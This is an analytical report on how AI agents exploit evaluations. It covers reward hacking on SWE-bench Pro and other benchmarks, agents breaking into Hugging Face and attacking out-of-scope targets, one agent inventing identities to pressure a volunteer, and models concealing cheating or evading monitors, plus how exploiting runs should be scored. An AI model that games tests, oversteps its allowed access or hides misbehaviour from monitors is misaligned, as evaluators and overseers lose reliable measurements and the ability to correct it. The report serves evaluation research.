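The attack has an advantage over any benchmark result as evidence of hacking ability, because no grader decided whether it had worked. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Some steps weren't difficult, because the credentials were already public. But the agents also discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that let them reach the open internet from OpenAI's test environment.

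The agents also showed they could coordinate. One inherited another's notes and organised hundreds of others, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances, because the results would help the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. The lower bound therefore applies to a large group with generous computing budgets, not to each agent alone.

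The agents' judgement was much less impressive than their hacking. They misread how OpenAI would score them and attacked another company for information they did not need. Many stopped running on 12 July, probably because something external shut them down before they could submit.

The incident is also weak evidence about how well the agents could do ExploitGym's intended tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents mostly cheated on tasks that may have been impossible to solve as intended, so their cheating doesn't show that they would have failed on solvable tasks.

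### Possible and reliable

A single success shows that something is possible, but it says little about how often it will happen. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes a model's accuracy, which is its chance of success in one attempt, from its capability, which is whether it has more than a negligible chance of producing a correct answer at all. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

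1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If 20,000 agents each make one attempt at something that works once in 10,000 tries, there is an 86% chance that at least one will succeed. The most impressive discoveries in the Hugging Face incident may therefore have been beyond most of the agents. But these agents did not work independently. When one found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, it told the others, and hundreds were soon using a method that most might not have found on their own.

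One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but a long run of failures doesn't prove that it can't. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates that after 128 attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%, at 95% confidence. When OpenAI released the finished o1 in December 2024, it reported that it had not seen the reward hacking that o1-preview had shown on hacking tasks. This doesn't mean that o1 lacked the skills, because o1-preview had needed a misconfigured network to use them.

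*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference between solving a task sometimes and solving it reliably. It uses an invented model that gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. In one version, the model solves nine tasks on every attempt. In another, it solves each of the same nine on some attempts but never on all four. Both versions can solve nine tasks, but a user could rely only on the first.

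AISI's *Incident Report* shows how hard it is to estimate a rate from observed exploits. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with internet access, and in 10 runs (about 8%) an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and says that it can't yet estimate how likely it is elsewhere.

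The rate can also change without any change in the model's skills. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

To measure how reliably a model can do something, evaluators need many attempts and must check that the successes are genuine. *CyberBinGym* (2026) does this for the difficult hacking skill of using a software update to work out how to attack the version it repairs. Its researchers checked records of the agents' attempts to exclude reward hacking. The best agent identified the vulnerability in 88 of 100 tasks but produced a working attack in only 20. When the researchers retried those 20 with standard protections turned on, it succeeded in two.

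## Do abler models exploit tests more often?

If exploiting a test is a sign of general capability, abler models should do it more often. On SWE-bench Pro, exploits became more common as models improved, then less common. The share of passed tasks with a confirmed exploit rose from 2% to 68% between two OpenAI models and from 24% to 73% between two Anthropic models. It then fell to 0% and 11%, respectively, in their even abler successors.

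Greater ability could raise or lower the rate at which models exploit tests. A more capable model can find more exploits, but it also needs them less because it can do more of the tasks as intended. The rate also depends on the model's tendency to exploit tests, which training can change without changing its skills.

### How Scale AI audited the passes

The figures come from Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks and supplies data for training AI models. They examined 3,810 trajectories that had received full credit, in 29 cohorts, each covering one model's runs on one benchmark. Besides SWE-bench Pro, the benchmarks were MCP Atlas (using online tools), SWE Atlas TW (writing tests for software), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) and Agents' Last Exam (specialist computer work, such as reconstructing a robot's joints from 3D files). They left out failed runs,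 so the audit didn't measure how often models tried exploits that didn't work.

A program first scanned each trajectory for warning signs, such as searches of the git history or contact with outside websites. If the agent had read the history, the program compared what the agent saw with what it submitted. A language model then read the trajectory and gave the pass one of three labels:

- **Legitimate:** the solution reflects the intended capability. The judge assumed this unless it found evidence against it.
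- **Unearned:** the solution doesn't reflect the intended capability, but there is too little evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the test.
- **Violation:** the pass is unearned, and the trajectory shows the mechanism, knowing choice and bearing on the grade that Luo and colleagues require before they blame the model.

A second judge then argued the other side. If the first had accepted a pass, the second looked for a violation without knowing the first verdict. If the first had called the pass unearned, the second checked whether the evidence supported the first judge's reasons. When the two disagreed, a different model decided. This process changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

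The judges matched the human labels on all 31 trajectories used to check them, but those were less than 1% of the audit, and a perfect score on 31 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. The check included only trajectories on which the two researchers had agreed, so it left out the eight disputed cases, which were probably the hardest. On the simpler question of whether a pass was earned, the researchers agreed 87% of the time, but their statistics imply that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement.

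These doubts matter less for SWE-bench Pro than for the other benchmarks, because an agent's trajectory records the commands it uses to copy a fix from the git history.

### A rise and a fall

Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company on tasks that all the models had passed, although the newest models passed fewer tasks. They counted a task as a violation if any passing attempt at it was a violation.

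| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Tasks compared | Violations | Violation rate | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 4% |

The rise is too large to be due to chance. Among Anthropic's models, Fable 5 exploited 25 tasks that Opus 4.7 had passed without a violation, and the reverse happened only once. The rise between these two models may be understated, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task in which to commit a violation, while Fable 5 had one.

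For OpenAI's models, undeserved credit (the last column) rose less sharply than confirmed exploitation. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, undeserved credit rose from 30% to 70% of the tasks, while confirmed exploitation rose from 2% to 68%. The increases differ mainly because GPT-5.1 had 29 passes that the judges called unearned but couldn't confirm as violations.

The steep rise was also largely confined to this benchmark. On the other four, no model had a violation rate above 13%, and on MCP Atlas none was above 4%. The audit's main finding about newer models is that they became much more likely to use answers that had been left accessible to them.

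Exploit rates fell as the models' general ability increased. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, calls Fable 5.1 the most capable public model at its release "by a healthy margin". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on a set of long hacking scenarios, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranking these models by exploit rate would have put the weaker ones first.

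### Passes that disappear

Luo and colleagues calculated their exploit rates from the tasks that each model passed. A model that stops exploiting a task may solve it properly or fail it, and if it fails, the task drops out of the calculation. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had exploited 12 of those 13. This suggests that Fable 5 had received credit through exploits for tasks it couldn't have done as intended.

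The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Fable 5 had exploited most of the tasks. A random 13 of its 49 passes would include nine or ten exploited ones on average, and 12 or more about 7% of the time. Each model also had only one attempt, so Fable 5.1 may have been unlucky on some tasks.

The lost passes explain only a small part of the fall in the violation rate. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 67% and Fable 5.1's was 11%. Fable 5.1 legitimately passed at least 20 tasks that Fable 5 had exploited. GPT-6 Astra passed at least 63 of the 71 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited, with no confirmed violations.

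Dividing by the number of tasks attempted avoids the problem. Opus 4.7 committed violations on 22 of 70 tasks (31%), Fable 5 on 39 (56%) and Fable 5.1 on 4 (6%), so the rate still rises and then falls.

The lost passes affect the benchmark score more. Fable 5 passed 74% of the 70 tasks and Fable 5.1 only 51%, which would look like a large loss of ability on a leaderboard. On MCP Atlas, where violations were rare, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 (74% against 70%). But Fable 5.1 scored ten points lower on Terminal-Bench, where Fable 5 had only one violation, so exploits cannot explain every drop.

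### Ability and exploitation measured together

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models succeeded at a set of tasks and how often they exploited them. In one task, an agent has to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. The answers are also in a nearby metadata file that the instructions don't mention. OpenAI's o3 found the file and copied the answers in two steps.

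Across all 13 models, the correlation between success rate and exploit rate works out to about 0.26, which is weak and, with so few models, could easily be chance. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often (88.5% and 87.9% of the time), but Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, while o3 used one in 11.8% of runs.

Training made a much larger difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a design and their initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Their success rates were close (77.8% and 81.2%), but V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is consistent with the increase in exploits that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found after reinforcement learning.

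GPT-5.6 Sol also exploited tests more than its ability would suggest. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The cheating made METR's measurement of the model's ability unreliable, but METR believed, based on other evidence, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

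METR also pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and offers them more for higher scores. As of 2025, it knew of only one case of someone cheating the way models do, although people occasionally cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

### Harder tasks and visible graders

Developers and testers give abler models harder tasks, so exploitation could rise with each new model because the tasks have changed. METR found in 2025 that o3 exploited the test in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks (30.4% of runs, according to Luo and colleagues). On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually used an exploit in every run METR generated. o3's rates on the two benchmarks differ far more than most models' rates on a single benchmark.

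METR suggested three explanations. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different agent software. METR also detected exploits differently on the two benchmarks. For RE-Bench, researchers inspected unusually high scores and then read every run on the affected types of task. For HCAST, they reviewed only runs that another model had flagged. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older Claude model, each missed exploits that the other found. This difference in detection could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

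Thaman tested difficulty more directly by making harder versions of the tasks while leaving the exploits unchanged. Solving a task without an exploit then took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. For o3 it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and for Opus 4.5 from zero to 1.2%.

Exploitation also rose sharply when agents had to complete five linked tasks in a row. The fifth task was the first whose final check they couldn't perform themselves. Thaman thinks this loss of feedback encouraged shortcuts, whereas METR suspects a visible scoring function encouraged them. Both could be right, since an agent can see what to exploit in a visible grader but can't be sure that honest work will pass a hidden one. But Thaman's longer chains also involved more work, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the hidden checks.

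METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, at least 16% of apparently successful runs involved cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

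The 16% figure has a denominator problem like the one in Scale AI's audit. Suppose an agent uses an exploit in 5% of its runs, always successfully, and works honestly in the rest. If its honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, exploits make up about 5.5% of its successes. On harder tasks, where honest attempts succeed 25% of the time, they make up about 17%, even though the agent cheats no more often. A high share of cheating among successes on long tasks can mean that honest successes are rare. The 80% figure doesn't have this problem, because its denominator is all attempts.

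Luo and colleagues compared models on the same SWE-bench Pro tasks, so task difficulty cannot explain the rise in exploit use there. If anything, those tasks should have been easier for the newer models, leaving less need for exploits.

### Instructions and open access

METR added different instructions to one task and ran o3 on each version 20 times. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and it planned an exploit in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs.

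A newer model responded much more to the wording. AISI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the rules excluded it more explicitly. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't prove that newer models follow such rules better. But Astra's results do show that one sentence in the instructions can change the rate by more than many models differ from each other.

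Exploit rates also depend on access, because an agent can copy a fix only if it can reach it. Luo and colleagues mention an audit by Cursor in which Opus 4.8 looked up the fix online in 57% of 731 trajectories and searched the git history in 9%. Luo and colleagues did not standardise access in their own audit. If the newest models had less access to the answers than their predecessors, their exploit rates could have fallen without any change in the models. Luo and colleagues raise this possibility and decline to attribute the fall to better alignment (closer agreement between a model's behaviour and what people want from it).

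Some routes remained open, and the judges still recorded seven cases of copying from forbidden sources by Fable 5.1 and one by Astra across the five benchmarks, down from 33 by Fable 5 and 84 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Better behaviour or better concealment?

Developers may have trained the newest models to exploit tests less. OpenAI says that Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks. In one test of whether this carried over to new situations, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in a nearby system that the agent was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

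Lack of skill probably doesn't explain Astra's restraint, because taking the planted flag was about as hard as solving one of ExploitGym's easier problems. In a second test, which OpenAI built after Astra's training ended, agents met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

The alternative is that exploits have become harder to detect. METR raised this worry in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's open misbehavior somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. About ten weeks later, OpenAI released Astra, which does show fewer bad tendencies.

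If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it using an exploit, training may discourage exploits in general but also favour those that the monitor misses. METR warned in 2025 that this could drive exploitation "underground" and suggested fixing the flaw in the test instead of punishing the model. Some models already hide what they have done. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer and then widened its margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

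Astra gives some grounds for this worry. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. It was also more likely to mention that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique of the system card, questions the planted-flag result for a similar reason.

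Concealment is a poor explanation for the fall on SWE-bench Pro. Copying from the git history requires commands, which the log records even if the model's reasoning doesn't mention them. A model that didn't state its intentions might avoid the label "violation", but the judges could still have called its pass unearned, and they did so for only 4 of Astra's 96 tasks. They could have missed an exploit that looks like ordinary work, such as writing out a fix remembered from training. But for that to explain the fall, Astra would have had to replace dozens of obvious exploits with undetectable ones, and there is no evidence that it did.

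A model might also behave well because it suspects someone is watching. That would make its behavior elsewhere harder to predict, but it would still have passed the test without exploiting it. If Astra wrote a fix itself only because it expected an audit, it still showed that it could write the fix.

OpenAI also compared the two models on 54,218 coding tasks based on its employees' past use, which gave the models fewer signs that they were being tested. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the view that Astra's behaviour had improved, though the monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's is less revealing. Even so, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 12% of AISI's simulated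 challenges when the rules didn't mention the internet.

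## Should an exploiting run be scored as a failure, a success or not at all?

An evaluator that catches a model exploiting a test can count the run as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out of the results. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a task the model can complete. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the exploiting runs.

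### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

For most tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to make an attempt and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the model six times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

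ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The left side is the log odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. Each doubling of the task length lowers the log odds by β. Setting the left side to zero gives the 50% time horizon:

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, but the model doesn't pass every task of that length half the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

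The curve is least reliable for long tasks, because METR has few of them. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the set of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and uses estimates for the rest. It warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

With so few tasks, a handful of results can move the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from hacking contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed them all. The shape of the curve is also an assumption, and nobody can check it beyond the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes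 to five hours.

Suppose a test has tasks of only two lengths, so the curve goes exactly through both success rates. On one-hour tasks, 90% of a model's runs are clean passes. On 16-hour tasks, 30% are clean passes, 40% are passes that used an exploit, and 30% are failures without an exploit. If exploits count as failures, the success rate on the long tasks is 30% and the horizon is 7.4 hours. If the evaluator drops the exploiting runs, the success rate is 50% and the horizon is 16 hours. If exploits count as successes, the success rate is 70% and the horizon is 91 hours, nearly six times the length of the longest task.

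### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR normally counts exploiting runs as failures. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

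METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways:

| Exploiting runs count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (dropped) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The estimates also differ widely relative to the pace of progress. METR estimates that the horizons of the leading models have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 20 months.

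METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest figure depends on METR having caught the exploits, because an unnoticed exploit counts as a success. It also treats the model as unable to do any task on which it cheated. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Dropping the exploiting runs left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

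The problem had come up in a milder form with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which METR added to its public chart in April 2026. According to an AI-generated article by Smith on gentic.news, based on results an observer had shared, the model had a horizon of about 5.7 hours with exploits counted as failures, and its high score appeared to come from gaming the test.

METR says it publishes a horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it is confident in. Nguyen and Fithian reported in October that the last model on the chart was Claude Mythos, from May 2026. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and that measuring them is becoming more difficult.

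METR still had to judge how dangerous GPT-5.6 Sol was, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Neither pointed to a large advance. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities.

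This evidence is weaker than a sound measurement would have been. A trend based on earlier models can't show a sudden jump, and the other benchmark scores may have included exploited passes too. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But METR only had to rule out a very large advance, not choose between 11 and 71 hours, and rough evidence may be enough for that.

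### What each scoring rule assumes

Suppose a model makes 100 runs, of which 40 are clean passes, 30 are honest failures and 30 are exploited passes. The evaluator wants to know how often the model would have passed if it had not been able to exploit the test. If q is the chance that an exploiting run would otherwise have been a clean pass, the clean pass rate would be

(40 + 30q) / 100.

An evaluator who counts exploits as failures assumes that q = 0 and gets 40%. One who counts them as successes assumes that q = 1 and gets 70%. Dropping the exploiting runs leaves 40 passes out of 70, or 57%, which is equivalent to assuming that the exploiting runs would have passed at the same rate as the others (q = 4/7).

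Dropping exploiting runs from the score can look like a neutral compromise. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests agents on games with built-in exploits, does something similar. It reports a "hack-free win rate", which is the agent's chance of winning a game in which it uses no exploit. It reports the rate of exploitation separately and plots it against task difficulty.

Difficulty matters because dropping the exploiting runs is misleading if models exploit hard tasks more often, as all 13 models in Thaman's experiments did. Suppose half of the 100 runs were on easier tasks and half on harder ones:

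| Tasks | Clean passes | Honest failures | Exploited passes | Pass rate after dropping exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 36 | 9 | 5 | 80% |
| Harder | 4 | 21 | 25 | 16% |
| All | 40 | 30 | 30 | 57% |

If the exploiting runs would otherwise have passed as often as the other runs on tasks of the same difficulty, the five on easier tasks would have produced four clean passes and the 25 on harder tasks another four. That makes q = 8/30, or about 0.27, and the clean pass rate 48%. Dropping the exploits gave 57% because it removed half of the hard runs but only a tenth of the easy ones, which in effect made the test easier.

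Even 48% could be wrong, because q also depends on when the model looks for an exploit. If it does so only after getting stuck on an honest attempt, most of its exploiting runs would otherwise have failed, and q is close to zero. If it looks for an exploit before trying anything else, it may exploit many tasks that it could easily have done honestly, which would make q higher.

METR's curve partly corrects for difficulty by accounting for each task's length. But the correction works only if some runs remain at each length. GPT-5.6 Sol had no runs left on several long tasks, so the curve at those lengths depended more heavily on the remaining tasks.

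### Running the task again without the exploit

Evaluators can estimate q by closing the exploit, running the same model again on each task as many times as it exploited that task, and calculating the share of these new runs that pass cleanly.

The few available estimates of q are far apart. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers to 11 BrowseComp questions, Claude Opus 4.6 got eight of them right, so q was about 0.73. Luo and colleagues found a much lower value on the robot-reconstruction task from Agents' Last Exam, which three models had passed by downloading a published description of the robot. When the researchers cut off network access and gave each model three new attempts, only Claude Fable 5 passed, and only once, so q was 1/9, or about 0.11, for the three models together.

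Both samples are small, with 95% intervals of about 0.39 to 0.94 for the BrowseComp questions and almost zero to 0.48 for the robot task. But they are enough to show that no fixed rule suits every case. Counting exploits as failures on the BrowseComp questions, or as successes on the robot task, would have been badly wrong.

In the example with 100 runs, 30 independent reruns would usually be enough to estimate q to within about 0.18, and therefore the clean pass rate to within about five percentage points. The scoring rules alone leave a range of 30 percentage points.

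The estimate can still be biased, because closing an exploit may change the task in other ways. Without network access, Fable 5 could not install a software library for working with 3D files, so it wrote its own program to read them. The repaired task was probably harder for an honest agent than the original, so 0.11 is probably too low.

An incomplete repair causes the opposite error. On a SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the git command that had revealed protected material, but a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere. In one of seven new attempts, the model read it. Counting such a run as a clean pass would make the estimate of q too high, so an evaluator has to check the new runs for exploits as carefully as the old ones.

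### Which rule is best for comparing models?

Suppose we compare Model A, the model with 40 clean passes, to Model B, which has 55 clean passes, 45 honest failures and no exploits. If exploits count as successes, A scores higher, 70% to 55%. If the evaluator drops them, A still leads, 57% to 55%. B ranks first only if exploits count as failures.

Counting exploits as successes therefore penalises Model B for following the rules. It also rewards developers whose models exploit tests, since a higher place on a leaderboard brings attention and customers. Counting exploits as failures is the better default for a public ranking.

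Counting exploiting runs as failures also gives a useful measure that requires no assumption about q. Model A did the task as intended in 40 of its 100 runs. That 40% rate estimates how often the model will do what a user asks in conditions like those of the test.

The same figure is less useful to someone whose own projects contain no leaked answers or faulty graders. On those projects, Model A would have to do the work, and its success rate would depend on q. If q were 0.27, as in the example with easier and harder tasks, A would pass 48% of the time and B would still be ahead. If q were 0.73, as for the BrowseComp questions, A would pass 62% of the time and would be the more capable model despite its exploits.

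Exploiting runs also complicate time horizons, which many people use to track progress from one model to the next. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any model's exact horizon. A consistent scoring rule helps measure that slope only if models exploit tests at a fairly steady rate, and the rates on SWE-bench Pro rose steeply and then fell. Counting exploits as failures makes a model that exploits heavily look weaker than it is. If its successor stops exploiting, part of the apparent gain in ability comes from a change in behaviour.

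### Which rule is best for detecting danger?

A teacher who gives zero to a student caught cheating has imposed a reasonable penalty but hasn't found out what the student knows. Similarly, a model that copies an answer in a test for dangerous abilities may also be able to do the task without copying. If the evaluator records a failure, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards.

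Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can pass half of a set of dangerous tasks. Model A, with its 40 clean passes and 30 exploits, would get the safeguards if exploits counted as successes but not if they counted as failures.

The rule matters only when the threshold lies between the two scores. If the model exceeds the threshold even when its exploits count as failures, the developer needs the safeguards whatever q is. If the model stays below the threshold even when every exploit counts as a success, its exploits give no reason for concern about that ability. When the threshold lies in between, the evaluator should run the tasks again without the exploit or look for other evidence, as METR did. Until the evaluator has an answer, the developer should assume that the model has crossed the threshold, because missing a dangerous ability is usually worse than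 adding unnecessary safeguards for a few weeks.

However, an evaluator shouldn't report the higher score as the model's ability. Taken literally, a horizon of more than 270 hours would have meant that GPT-5.6 Sol was a huge advance, which METR had reason to doubt. If every leaked answer led to a warning about a model's ability, developers would soon have good reason to ignore the warnings.

The higher score isn't a true upper limit either. It counts every exploited task as one the model could have passed, but it still counts the tasks the model failed without exploits as failures. The model might pass some of those with better tools, more attempts or more computing power.

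In a test of hacking ability, the exploit may be the most important result. Anyone who saw only a score of zero for the agents that broke into Hugging Face would not have known about the attack. Evaluators should describe what an exploit involved and what skills it required, however they score the run.

METR focused on GPT-5.6 Sol's capability because it thinks that capability, more than alignment, currently limits the risk of people catastrophically losing control of AI. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. How often a model exploits tests would then be an important safety result in its own right.

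### What to publish beside the score

Since a company choosing a model and a government assessing its dangers need different figures, evaluators should publish enough for each to calculate its own. For Model A, the evaluator would report 40% clean passes, 30% honest failures and 30% exploited passes, with a range of 40% to 70% for the rate at which the model would pass without exploits. If the evaluator had rerun the exploited tasks, it would add its estimate of q. METR's three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good example, because a reader who saw only 11.3 hours would not have known how much the result depended on how exploits were scored.

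Luo and colleagues also recommend publishing an exploit figure beside the score. They propose the "integrity gap", the share of passes that came from exploits. For Model A this is 30 out of 70, or 43%, whereas exploits make up 30% of all its runs. Evaluators should say which figure they are reporting, since the two are easy to confuse.

The range is reliable only if the evaluator has searched thoroughly for exploits. If five of Model A's 40 apparently clean passes were unnoticed exploits, the lower end would be 35% instead of 40%. Readers therefore need to know how the evaluator searched. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends reporting the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the tests or the scoring code, and whether the behaviour continues once the loophole is closed.

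*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, publishes a list of the exploit attempts it counted, with the reward that each run received. Language models read every run in the audit, and researchers checked each counted exploit by hand against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader. They counted an attempt only if the commands themselves showed its purpose, and they included attempts that the agent later reversed or that the system blocked.

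*OWE-Bench* counts failed attempts, so the number of attempts is not the same as the number of exploited passes. An agent might try to read a hidden answer, fail, and then solve the task honestly. Treating that run as a failure would understate the agent's ability, while leaving the attempt out of the record would hide something about its behaviour. *OWE-Bench* also lists 11 borderline cases that it does not count, such as an agent running its own measurements through an edited copy of a checker. Readers who disagree with those decisions can look up the steps and recalculate the results.

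## Do people approve wrong answers because they are well argued?

Someone has to notice that an answer passed by exploiting the evaluation before an evaluator can decide how to score it. When a wrong answer has convinced a human judge, noticing this means comparing the judge's verdict with the ground truth.

In several experiments, people often approved wrong answers, especially when they lacked the time or knowledge to check them. It is less clear how much the arguments for those answers contributed, because people also approved many wrong answers that came with no argument.

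### Four measures of a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge reads 100 answers, half of them right and half wrong:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| All answers | 75 | 25 | 100 |

- **Approval rate:** the share of all answers that the judge approves, here 75%.
- **Error rate:** the share of verdicts that are mistaken. The judge approved 30 wrong answers and rejected 5 right ones, so the error rate is 35%.
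- **False positive rate:** the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, here 30 out of 50, or 60%.
- **False trust:** the share of approved answers that are wrong, here 30 out of 75, or 40%.

False trust depends on how often the model is right as well as on the judge. If the same judge read 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, we would expect the judge to approve 81 right answers and 6 wrong ones. False trust would fall to 7%, although the judge would be just as easy to fool. Someone deciding whether to rely on approved answers needs to know the false trust, but the false positive rate is the better measure of whether wrong answers are convincing.

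The false positive rate can also mislead on its own, because a judge who approves everything has a rate of 100% no matter how well the answers are argued. It helps to compare the approval rates for right and wrong answers, which are 90% and 60% in the example.

### Training a model on a judge's approval

The best-known experiment on this problem comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wanted to know whether RLHF, the training method that uses people's preferences, makes a model better at a task or only better at seeming right. They distinguished three rewards:

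- The true reward is whether the answer is correct.
- The human reward is whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the person's verdict, and it is the only one the model trains on.

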